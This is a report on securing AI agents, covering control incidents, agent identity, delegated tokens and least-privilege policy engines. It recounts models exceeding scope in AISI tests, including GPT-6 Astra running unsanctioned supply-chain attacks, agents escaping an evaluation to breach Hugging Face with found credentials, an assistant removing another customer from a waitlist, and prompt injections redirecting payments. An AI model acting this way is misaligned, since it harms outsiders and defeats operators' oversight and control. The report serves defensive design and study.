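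Anthropic describes four incidents that involved both an agent's actions and human error. An evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The US agencies include the exploitation of a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" among their examples, so an operator's mistake does not by itself exclude an event from the definition. It is less clear that Claude's actions were uninstructed, because the evaluation called for hacking and the instructions were wrong about where it would take place.

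### When the agent may look for gaps

In practice 1.8, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design controls that expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators therefore have to plan for more harm than in David C's worst case, in which an attacker directly controls the agent's tools, because an agent that looks for gaps can also use anything left open by mistake.

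If an employee leaves the administrator's password for the supplier file in a shared folder, a fraudster who writes invoices is unlikely to know about the folder, but the assistant might find it while searching for a missing order. The company can no longer rely on outsiders' ignorance of a mistake to keep it harmless.

AISI measured how often models take such openings by giving five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. The Decoder reports that all five sometimes used shortcuts, workarounds or explicitly prohibited actions. The rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Hacking tasks reward the search for weaknesses, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an invoice assistant would do the same.

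AISI later tested models' ability to attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI planted no attack path in the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A misconfigured router gave the models an advantage AISI had not intended, letting them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

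AISI had told these models to attack, so the result is not evidence that they would do so without being told. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and no security team was watching. But the models used a gap that remained even though specialists had designed and reviewed the network for security. A company with an ordinary network should expect more such gaps.

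Recovery also differs when the agent caused the incident. In Green's account of the later practices, an organisation should pause similar agents and check them for the same failure. If the incident happened during training, the organisation should also avoid recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Retraining a model might teach it to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour, a risk that doesn't arise when deleting a malicious invoice.

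### AISI's simulation of out-of-scope attacks

After the July incident, AISI built a test to find out how common such behaviour was. It concerns supply-chain attacks, in which someone puts malicious code into software that other people will install. In the basic design, the model receives a cybersecurity challenge, and the test measures whether it attacks people or organisations unrelated to the challenge (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026)).

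*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes 90 scenarios that AISI ran on the model after some early testing. An auditor model ran the simulation, so no live system was at risk, and it could roll the conversation back to correct its own mistakes. Most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces a long history, as in Codex. Such messages had played a part in the July incident, perhaps because a summary can make the limits in the original instructions less clear. AISI again switched off the cyber safeguards, which it thinks would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

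Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI tightened the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems. In practice 1.3, the US agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about scope. Such instructions are worth giving, if only because they make a later breach easier to recognise, but AISI's result is a reason not to rely on them alone.

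Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An accounts-payable company could easily create the same problem by answering its assistant's questions automatically. Such an answer doesn't direct the assistant to make any particular payment, so a bad payment would probably still count as uninstructed, but the company would have missed its best chance to stop it.

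AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have acted differently when it noticed signs that the environment was not real. A model might attack more freely in a simulation, where nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it appears to be under test.

OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in its own safety report on Astra, finding the model better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both findings could be correct, because a model can stay in scope more often across everyday coding work and still do worse in scenarios designed around one known failure. An operator should give more weight to the test that is closer to its own use, though neither closely resembles paying invoices.

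### Outsiders who are harmed

The agencies define a control incident by the operator's rules, and state that it may or may not affect an external party. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The definition gives this complaint some support. If an operator sets loose rules, its agent can harm a stranger without breaking them, and the harm does not count as a control incident. Harm caused by a prompt injection does not count either, although the damage may be identical.

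The practices offer outsiders more than the definition does. Under practice 2.3, an organisation should give affected third parties channels for reporting incidents to it. This is useful because the victim may notice first. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents in July, and OpenAI only later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its evaluations. Under practice 8, in Green's summary, the operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those who were not the final target. It should also share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the victims' response. AISI had already done something similar in July, when it worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software projects, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

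All of this is voluntary and comes after the harm. A reporting channel is useless to a victim who does not know whom to contact. The maintainer who received the malicious code in July was dealing with invented people, whose identities would not have pointed to a British government institute. Outsiders therefore depend more on the preparatory practices, such as limits on network access, which can keep an agent from reaching them. Green also expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether an operator acted reasonably. If courts agree, an injured outsider could cite an operator's failure to follow the practices as evidence of negligence, even though no agency required them.

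## Agent identity: which agent acted, and for whom

The maintainer who received malicious code in July had only invented names to identify who sent it. An operator can have almost as much trouble identifying who acted in its own systems. Suppose a clerk, the accounts-payable assistant and the research agent all log in to the payment system as "finance". If money goes missing, the records show only that "finance" sent it, and the company may have to suspend all three while it investigates.

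An agent's identity is the identifier that systems use to distinguish it from every other agent, program and person. People easily confuse it with the agent's credential, the model the agent runs on, and the user the agent works for.

The assistant remains the same agent even if the company replaces its credential (a secret or signed token) every hour. But if a thief copies the credential, the payment system records the thief's requests under the assistant's identity. In August 2026, NIST warned in *Back to the Future* that a static API key (a fixed secret that one program presents to another) does not prove identity, because anyone who has the key can use it.

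The model's name does not identify the agent either, since many companies can build agents on the same model. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, points out in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that two agents that share a model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ.

The user is the person the agent acts for. If a clerk called Ana asks the assistant to process today's invoices, a useful record of each payment names both Ana and the assistant, so that anyone reading it can see that software made the payment and who asked for it.

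### Copies, replacements and short lives

Suppose the company runs two copies of the assistant, and one reads a malicious invoice and saves false bank details. If the copies share an identity, the payment records don't show which one to stop, and revoking the identity stops both. But if each copy has an unrelated identity, an engineer who finds a mistake in the copies' common instructions can't quickly find every copy that contains it.

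The company can solve this by giving the assistant one identity that lasts for its whole life and giving each running copy its own identifier. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM, recommends both in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The paper's appendix is less demanding and suggests separate identities for running copies that work with sensitive or regulated data. Supplier payments are a good candidate because the company may need to stop one copy quickly.

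Replacing the model is harder to classify, because the assistant may keep its name, tools and notes while its behaviour changes considerably. CoSAI keeps the identity stable and asks operators to record the code and model versions, so they can connect an action to the agent's state at the time. For high-risk agents it adds attestation, a cryptographic check that the expected software is running in the expected place. If the loaded model doesn't match a signed list of approved versions, the system blocks high-impact actions and starts to revoke the agent's access. This guards against an attacker who swaps the model while the agent keeps its credentials.

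Attestation can confirm that the company installed the intended model, but the new model may still be worse at assessing invoices. A company that rents its model over the internet has no model file to check, so it depends on the provider's version label. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities change while its trust and authorisation stay the same. The practical solution is for the company to keep the agent's name and review its permissions whenever the model changes.

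A sub-agent might exist for only ten seconds, long enough to look up one supplier and report back. Its credential should expire about as quickly, but the record of its identity must last much longer, because an investigator may ask about the sub-agent months later. Kantara also warns of orphaned identities that remain active after an operator retires an agent, and of dormant credentials that attackers can exploit. So the company should revoke the sub-agent's access when it finishes, but keep a record of its identifier and the name of the agent that started it.

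Giving every sub-agent a separate identity creates extra work. A separate identity is most useful when the sub-agent calls tools or reads text that its parent does not. If a sub-agent only adds up figures that its parent gave it, recording its work under the parent's identity probably loses little information.

### Identity and Privilege Abuse

OWASP's ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, covers two problems that can occur separately. An agent may do more than it should under its own identity, in which case the records still show which agent acted. Or it may do only what its user could do, but with the user's login, so nobody can tell which of them acted. A company that reads ASI03 only as a warning about excessive permissions will miss the second problem.

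CoSAI describes an invoice agent that has broad access to financial systems through a shared technical account. A prompt injection leads the agent to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, which appear under the shared account. In another CoSAI scenario, an agent reuses an engineer's credentials to change production settings, and the logs don't clearly show who made the changes.

A service account is an account that a company creates for programs instead of people. If five programs share one, the records show only that one of the five acted. A borrowed password is worse, because the records name the wrong actor. If an AI assistant logs in with Ana's password, an investigator may blame her for a payment she never saw. Ana could also make a fraudulent payment herself and plausibly blame the assistant. Security engineers use the term "non-repudiation" for evidence strong enough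 to prevent that kind of denial.

The OpenID group considers such sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members report that private equity firms have given assistants their partners' logins to email and document stores for work on mergers, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group names no firms and gives no counts, so these reports are evidence that the practice occurs in sensitive work, but they don't show how common it is.

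Borrowed logins also make it harder to detect ordinary intruders. Monitoring software often learns how a person normally behaves and raises an alert when an account departs from that pattern. If the assistant makes thousands of requests an hour as Ana, a burst of activity by an intruder may no longer look unusual. The company also can't cut off the assistant by changing the password without locking Ana out.

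A rule alone will not end the practice. In March the OpenID group noted that direct access to most language models still required static API keys. Some companies therefore put a proxy between the agent and the service, a program that adds the credential to each request so that even a hijacked agent never sees it. But this can bring back the original problem. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that one shared credential behind the proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs.

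CoSAI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts as a first step, but one of its own patterns gives a "crew" of collaborating agents a single service-account identity with a group label. That would show which crew made a payment, but the company would need a separate identifier in each request to tell which agent in the crew made it.

An operator that gives every agent its own identity still needs to guard other credentials. According to Kantara, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials during the July breach of Hugging Face and shared access information with each other. A service that receives a valid key can't easily tell whether the key's owner sent it. NIST recommends tokens that work only with a private key kept by the legitimate holder, so that a copied token is useless by itself. This helps much less if the agent that copied the token can also reach the machine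 that stores the private key.

### NIST's work in 2026

NIST took up these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. On 5 February it opened a consultation in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. They asked for views on several groups of questions:

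- Identification: which information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie identity to particular hardware, software or organisations.
- Authentication, meaning proof of identity: what counts as strong proof for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.
- Authorisation: how an agent can prove that it may perform an action, how to handle authority that it exercises for somebody else, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.
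- Auditing: how to keep verifiable records of actions and intentions, and connect them to a human authorisation.
- Prompt injection: how to prevent it, and how to limit the harm after it succeeds.

The proposal covered agents inside organisations, where operators have the most control. It left out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not have covered the maintainer's problem in July.

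The centre received around 650 e-mailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said more respondents wanted standards to evolve than to change radically. He also said standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of project. NIST has since decided to consider consumer uses as well.

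In its August post, NIST drew on these responses to describe mistakes people were already making: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under a user's local account, and excessive reliance on human approval, which people may start to give without thinking. NIST acknowledges that these mistakes are not new, but is concerned that companies are repeating them with software that acts faster than people and can search for leftover credentials. It advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking it to the user or system that operates it.

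NIST published ten design tenets on 27 October, in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- Investigators can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
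- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do remains separate from what it decides to try.
- Its actions go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

Separating permission from decision matters most for the invoice attack, because a hidden sentence should be able to change the decision but not the permission. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully satisfy every tenet. It plans to demonstrate solutions and publish a practice guide, so for now the tenets give an auditor principles but no detailed test.

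Parnes, whose company sells incident-response services, criticizes the US agencies' separate October practices for incidents for leaving identity systems and access tokens off the list of layers to monitor. The list covers only the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. The criticism is reasonable for a company that deploys an agent, because the company may not control the model or the machine but can still see the agent's logins to its own systems.

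### One delegation, step by step

Delegation means a person or system gives an agent limited authority to act on their behalf. Ana's request to process today's invoices can go through the following steps, which are close to CoSAI's example of an invoice-processing agent.

First, the assistant needs an identity that doesn't depend on Ana. The company can use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of standards for identifying workloads, or running programs. When the assistant starts, an identity service checks the program and the machine it runs on, then issues a short-lived signed document containing a name such as "invoice-agent" within the company's domain. The assistant can prove its identity with this document, so nobody has to store a permanent password in its configuration file.

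Next, Ana logs in through the company's usual system, without giving the assistant her password. Her login produces a signed token that stands for her and is separate from the assistant's document.

The assistant now needs a token that the payment service will accept. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, has an extension for this called token exchange. The assistant sends the company's authorisation server one token for Ana, as the subject, and one for itself, as the actor. The server checks both and applies the company's rules. If it approves, it issues a new token that might contain these fields:

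| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Ana | Identifies the person for whom the agent acts |
| Actor (`act`) | Invoice assistant, copy 2 | Identifies the agent that makes the request |
| Audience (`aud`) | Payment service | Limits where the token works |
| Scope (`scope`) | Propose payments | Limits the kind of operation |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes after issue | Limits how long the token works |

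Finally, the assistant presents the token to the payment service, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the audience. It also checks the permissions of both parties. Under the rule Thakker recommends, an agent working for one person can do only what both of them are allowed to do:

permitted actions = actions allowed to Ana ∩ actions allowed to the assistant

The symbol ∩ means the actions in both sets. If Ana may change supplier records but the assistant may not, the service refuses the assistant's request to change one. If the service accepts a payment, its record can name both Ana and the assistant.

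Token exchange can also produce a token that names only Ana. Identity specialists call this impersonation, because the service treats the assistant as though it were her. The same protocol produces both kinds of token, so the company can't tell from a supplier's claim that a product "supports token exchange" whether the agent will appear in the company's records.

Some work isn't done for an individual user. When the assistant checks the mailbox on a nightly schedule, it acts for the business, and Thakker would have it use its own identity and permissions. Naming Ana as the subject because she set up the schedule last year would create a false record. The company still needs someone responsible for the agent, and CoSAI recommends keeping the agent's owner and contact details in a central register.

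### When a second agent joins the chain

Suppose the assistant asks the research agent to look up a supplier in a company database. The research agent can exchange the token it received for a new one. Ana remains the subject and the research agent becomes the current actor. The token can keep the assistant as an earlier actor, nested inside the actor field:

Ana → invoice assistant → research agent → supplier database

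Under RFC 8693, the internet standard for token exchange, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider the current actor and the token's main fields, including the subject. It must not base the decision on earlier actors, which are listed for information only. In this example, the database bases its decision on Ana and the research agent, and the assistant's name serves as history for an investigator.

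This rule causes a problem when the request travels the other way. The research agent might read a malicious web page and ask the assistant to make a payment. If the assistant exchanges a token that came from the research agent, the payment service receives a token that names Ana as the subject and the assistant as the current actor, both of whom may propose payments. The token also lists the research agent as an earlier actor, which could help explain the fraud afterwards, but the standard doesn't let the service refuse the payment for that reason.

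The company can instead limit authority when it issues each token. CoSAI requires that delegated authority never exceed what the delegating party holds, and recommends reducing that authority at every step. CoSAI also recommends limiting the length of the delegation chain and cancelling all later delegations when somebody revokes an earlier one. For example, a research agent that receives only the right to look up suppliers has no payment authority to pass on.

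However, the assistant can be misled without using the research agent's token. If it acts on the research agent's message and pays with the token it already has from Ana, the payment record won't mention the research agent. A delegation chain records whose authority passed from one program to another, but a prompt injection works through text that needs no authority. In the original attack, too, the token correctly names Ana and the assistant, although a fraudster chose the account. Tracking prompts and data sources, which Booth and colleagues treat as a separate area of work, would have to show where the instructions came from.

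Information about earlier agents can also be lost when a chain crosses organisations. In the OpenID group's example, a person's own assistant contacts a vendor's customer-service agent, which contacts a delivery company's agent. The group says that existing token formats don't represent long chains cleanly, and that the last service may see only the last agent. The nested field in RFC 8693 can list the earlier agents, so part of the difficulty is getting every organisation to preserve it. The delivery company must also decide whether to trust names added by another organisation's server.

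### Identifiers for agents that meet strangers

Before the 2026 guidance, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) had suggested giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to people who deal with it. The paper compared these to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one Boeing 747 and lead to information about others of the same type. Its reasons included that investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that people may not know whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system.

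*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focused on the link between the agent and its user. It proposed adding credentials for agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login protocol built on OAuth. A service could then verify who had delegated authority to an agent, and within what limits, without a completely new identity system.

CoSAI and the OpenID Foundation both took this evolutionary approach in 2026. CoSAI wants companies to extend their existing identity systems rather than build a separate one for agents. For outside agents, CoSAI says a service can either register known agents in advance, which gives strong assurance but takes effort, or check signed, time-limited statements that the agent presents with each request. It advises treating unknown agents conservatively, for example by letting them read but not change anything.

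The OpenID group puts more emphasis on how a service decides whose signatures to trust. A valid signature from an unknown issuer shows little more than that the issuer has a key. The group proposes networks in which recognised authorities vouch for issuers and publish signed information about them. A service would refuse access if any check in the chain failed. The group's example is OpenID Federation, the foundation's own standard. The foundation has an interest in that choice, but services need a way to decide which issuers to trust whichever standard they use.

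These proposals might not have helped the maintainer in July, because an agent that invents people can also leave out its identifier. Identifiers help against such an agent only if recipients are more suspicious of senders without them. A bank can insist on identification, but an open software project that accepts help from strangers would lose some honest contributors if it did. NIST notes that companies may struggle even to distinguish an agent from a human on consumer websites, especially when the user has shared a password with the agent.

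### Safe behaviour and privacy

Critics object that verifying an agent's identity does not show that it will behave safely. A submission to NIST, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, argues that an agent could authenticate flawlessly, stay within its delegated authority and log every action, and still cause catastrophic harm. In Biometric Update's report, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raises the related problem that an agent can present a valid passkey (a cryptographic login credential) even though nobody has verified its specific intent.

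As the invoice attack illustrates, the objection is a valid argument against relying on identity alone, but NIST does not recommend doing that. According to Biometric Update, NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining delegation with least privilege, separate policies and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Identity supports these measures because a system can't apply the assistant's limits to a request unless it can identify the assistant as the sender.

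The submission would also add independent verification of safe behaviour to an agent's identity information. This could help a service choose which agents to admit, but a general label such as "safe" would overstate what had been verified. AISI and OpenAI ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra and formed quite different impressions of it, and an operator can change an agent's model, tools or instructions after any test. A statement would be more defensible if it named the version, the test and the date, and expired when the operator changed the agent.

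Privacy raises a harder trade-off. If Ana's shopping agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a travel agency could combine their records and learn a great deal about her, even if none of them knows her name. Tokens that also name the user reveal more. The risk grows as more businesses accept the identifier, because it then links more of a person's activity.

Identity systems can reduce this exposure. OpenID Connect already allows a login provider to give each service a different identifier for the same person, and an agent's identifier could work the same way. CoSAI recommends that organisations sharing a system each have their own set of agent identifiers that the others cannot look up. Giving each session its own identifier, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would also make tracking harder, provided the sessions had no common label.

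But if identifiers change, a shop that bans an abusive agent may not recognise it when it returns. One compromise is for the operator to give outsiders a temporary identifier and keep its own record of which agent and user it belongs to. The operator would reveal that link after a justified complaint. The shop can then report a specific agent without learning who Ana is. However, the operator still knows everything her agent does, and the shop relies on the operator to answer honestly.

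## Permissions: what an agent may do

A service that can identify the agent behind a request still needs rules about what that agent may do. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved removing anyone, and the assistant could not reverse the removal.

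An agent's abilities, its permissions and the needs of its task can be very different. Its abilities go beyond its permissions because they include whatever it could obtain indirectly, for example by finding an administrator's password. The accounts-payable assistant may be permitted to pay any supplier on file, and with a stolen password it could also change a supplier's bank details. Its task today only requires it to pay eleven particular invoices.

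Permission means only that a system will carry out a request, so it also differs from intended authority, which is what the people in charge wanted to allow. If the gym's software accepted the removal as an ordinary request, the assistant had permission for it, even though nobody at the gym would have wanted one customer's software to remove another customer.

### Effective permission

An operator can bring permission closer to intended authority by requiring every request to pass three tests. The user must have the right to the operation, the agent must have it too, and the current task must need it:

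effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

The rule for delegated tokens in the previous section covered only the user and the agent. Limiting permissions to what the task needs can narrow them much further. Suppose a finance assistant works through a service account that can perform 20 operations, including changing bank details and deleting records. Ana, the clerk, may perform 12 of them, and her current task needs only 3 of those 12: reading an invoice, looking up the order, and paying the supplier.

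| What the finance system checks | Operations an injected instruction can reach | Of these, operations the task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| The service account only | 20 | 17 |
| The service account and Ana's rights | 12 | 9 |
| The service account, Ana's rights and the task | 3 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, the assistant can perform eight operations that Ana cannot, so she could use it to exceed her authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies describe an insider who does this. In their example, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system, and someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking the user's rights would have prevented the deletion. Checking the task would have prevented it even if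 an administrator had sent the request, because installing a patch does not require deleting logs.

Sometimes the intersection does not include every permission the task needs. If Ana may not make payments, only two of the three operations remain and the assistant cannot finish. That is the right outcome, since the company evidently wants someone else to authorise payments.

Counting operations gives only a rough idea of the danger. All three arrangements let the attacker make payments, which may be the most harmful of the 20 operations. The company therefore also has to limit the arguments, the details the assistant supplies with each request. An attacker who can pay any amount to any account needs almost nothing else, but can steal little if the payment operation accepts only the account on file, the invoiced amount and an unpaid invoice. A forged invoice from a genuine supplier would still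 get through.

### Excessive Agency, Tool Misuse and least agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines Excessive Agency as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions. The definition applies whatever caused the output, so it covers a hallucinated account number as well as a hidden instruction. Excessive Agency is now third in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications.

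The 2025 text gives three root causes. A system has excessive functionality if it includes tools it does not need, such as a web-page fetcher in an application that never needs to open web pages. It has excessive permissions if a tool for reading one user's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's. It has excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking. OWASP advises developers to start by removing unnecessary tools, then unnecessary functions in the remaining tools.

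According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP applies ASI02, Tool Misuse, to an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a tool in an unsafe or unintended way, for instance to delete data, make too many calls to an outside service or leak information. The security vendor Fidelis Security says that OWASP treats ASI02 as the agent version of Excessive Agency. Fidelis gives the example of a support bot that is meant to look up past orders but can also issue refunds, because its token gives it more access than the task needs.

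The refund bot fits both categories, and removing one permission would fix it. Other cases of tool misuse involve no surplus permission. If the assistant pays a genuine invoice twice, it has used the one operation it certainly needs. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also includes unsafe chaining, in which the harm comes from a combination of calls. For example, an agent might reasonably have permission to read a customer list and to send e-mail, but it could use the two together to send the list to a stranger.

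OWASP's agent list recommends least agency, a broader principle than least privilege. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency limits the operations available to an agent, as least privilege does, and also limits how much the agent decides for itself, such as when to start, how many steps to take, whether to create sub-agents and when to proceed without asking.

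Suppose two assistants have the same three permissions. One prepares a batch of payments each afternoon and waits for a clerk to release it. The other watches the mailbox all night and pays whenever it judges an invoice ready. The second can make many more mistakes before anyone notices.

Enforcing limits on an agent's autonomy is largely a matter of applying least privilege, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following it. The company could instead give the first assistant permission to propose payments but not to make them, and could limit either assistant to office hours or to twenty payments a day. These are permissions with conditions attached, and Saltzer and Schroeder's rule already covers them.

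Least agency also applies before anyone writes a permission, when the company decides whether the work needs an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including eliminating processes of little value. Ordinary software can match an invoice number to an order and compare two amounts, and instructions hidden in white text cannot make it do anything else. The company could use a model only for invoices that this software cannot read.

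### Advice on entitlements

An entitlement is a right that an organisation has granted to an account or program. The six agencies recommend limiting each entitlement to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. For the assistant, "finance access" would become permission to pay suppliers on file between nine and ten this morning. When a sub-task needs extra rights, the system should grant them for that sub-task and revoke them as soon as it ends.

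The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets uses a third-party scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component and can reach account-management functions without a new check, because the agent still relies on the stored decision to allow access. The agencies want a central decision point to verify identity and authorisation for every request.

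Repeating a permission check helps only if the result can change. A rule that always allows the scheduling component will give the same result every time. The rule has to depend on the current task, or on warnings that someone has compromised the component.

Singapore's framework treats permissions as a matter of both overall system design and individual tools. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a badly built tool that fails to verify a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action. A company could set good limits for its assistant and still lose money if the payment tool did not check them. Khoo and colleagues also count altering an agent's permissions as a separate capability, which an organisation should assess as it would the ability to run code. An agent that can alter its own permissions could remove its other limits. The six agencies go further than assessment and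 would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

Access systems may not be able to express such narrow rights. NIST notes that traditional access tokens carry static, coarse permissions, and points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed ones. A token could then specify a payee and an amount instead of only "payments".

### Checking each call outside the model

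A policy engine is software that decides whether a proposed action complies with a set of rules. It sits between the model and the tools. Before the model's tool call runs, the engine checks the agent making the request, the operation, the arguments and the context. It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

The accounts-payable company might let the assistant pay an invoice of up to $5,000 if the account is on file, the amount matches the order and nobody has already paid it. It might send larger invoices that pass the same tests to a clerk and refuse everything else. Four calls would then have these results:

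| Call the model proposes | What the engine finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 311, $1,200, to the filed account | Everything matches and the invoice is unpaid | Run |
| Pay invoice 312, $900, to a new account | The account is not on file | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 311 a second time | The company has already paid it | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 313, $18,000, to the filed account | The amount matches but exceeds the limit | Hold for a clerk |

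The two refusals require different information. The engine can reject the new account using only the call and the supplier file, but it needs a record of earlier events to recognise the second payment. Preventing unsafe chaining would also require such a record, showing, for example, that the agent had read the customer list before it asked to send an e-mail.

The engine must also get its facts from a source that the model cannot alter. If the assistant fills in the field that records whether the goods have arrived, a hidden sentence can cause it to enter the wrong value. The engine should instead look up the delivery in the warehouse's records. For the same reason, the assistant should not have permission to edit the supplier file that the engine uses to check payments.

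Khoo and colleagues cite Progent and AgentSpec, both from 2025, which introduce languages for writing limits on an agent's privileges and enforce those limits while it runs. With such a language, a company can change a payment limit without retraining the model or rewriting the agent. But Khoo and colleagues find the wider body of work on controlling agents either too specific to one application or too general for organisations to put into practice.

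More recently, researchers at institutions under China's Ministry of Public Security described software that developers can embed in another application, the host, to run an agent on a local machine (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026, *Agentao*). The model only proposes actions, and the host authorises them. The same permission system covers all tools, whether they come from the host, plugins, outside servers or sub-agents. Without this, a plugin could make payments that the rules for the built-in payment tool forbid. The system also records its decisions so that the host can inspect them later.

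Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee and present their contribution as an architecture, not a benchmark result. They also note that standard agent benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its task and do not fully capture whether it stayed within its intended authority. A fair test of a policy engine would have to report both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes, because an engine that refused every call would score perfectly on attacks but be useless.

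Refusals can also help an attacker. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) warns that attackers increasingly map a system's tools and the limits of its guardrails before they attack. If the assistant tells a supplier by e-mail exactly why it refused an invoice, an attacker can adjust later invoices until one passes. The company should keep the detailed reason in its internal records and treat repeated refusals as a warning sign.

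### Why permissions fixed in advance suit agents badly

Some researchers doubt that any fixed set of permissions can control an agent. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional access control relies on software being predictable. A system checks a program once and grants it privileges on the assumption that it will keep following its business logic. But an agent's behaviour depends on the text it has just read, so the agent can become less trustworthy while its permissions stay the same.

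An agent with permission to read e-mail can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. A list of allowed operations cannot separate these uses unless it also specifies which messages the agent may read and what it may do with their contents.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that no checker can examine any given agent in advance and always determine whether it would ever violate its permissions. If such a checker existed, one could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes the system's files if, and only if, that program eventually stops. The checker's result for that agent would show whether the program stops, but computer scientists have long known that no general method can determine this for every program.

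The proof is sound for agents with unlimited memory and time, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It shows that no method can predict every agent's behaviour. A policy engine can still refuse when the agent asks to delete the files, which requires no prediction. The more serious difficulty is that a harmful request can look the same as a legitimate one, as in the e-mail example.

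Their alternative is to let permission vary with trust and risk. They divide trust in the agent's current state by the risk of the proposed action:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

The system runs an action if its margin is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the margin is below a lower one, and leaves the decision to a person if the margin is in between. As an invented example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, and a payment has a risk of 0.5. If trust in the information is 0.9 and trust in the plan is 0.8, the margin is 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.44, and a clerk has to approve the payment. If the assistant then reads a stranger's e-mail and trust in its information falls to 0.4, the margin falls to 0.64 and the system blocks the payment. Looking up an order has a risk of only 0.2, so its margins in the same two situations are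 3.6 and 1.6, and it runs in both.

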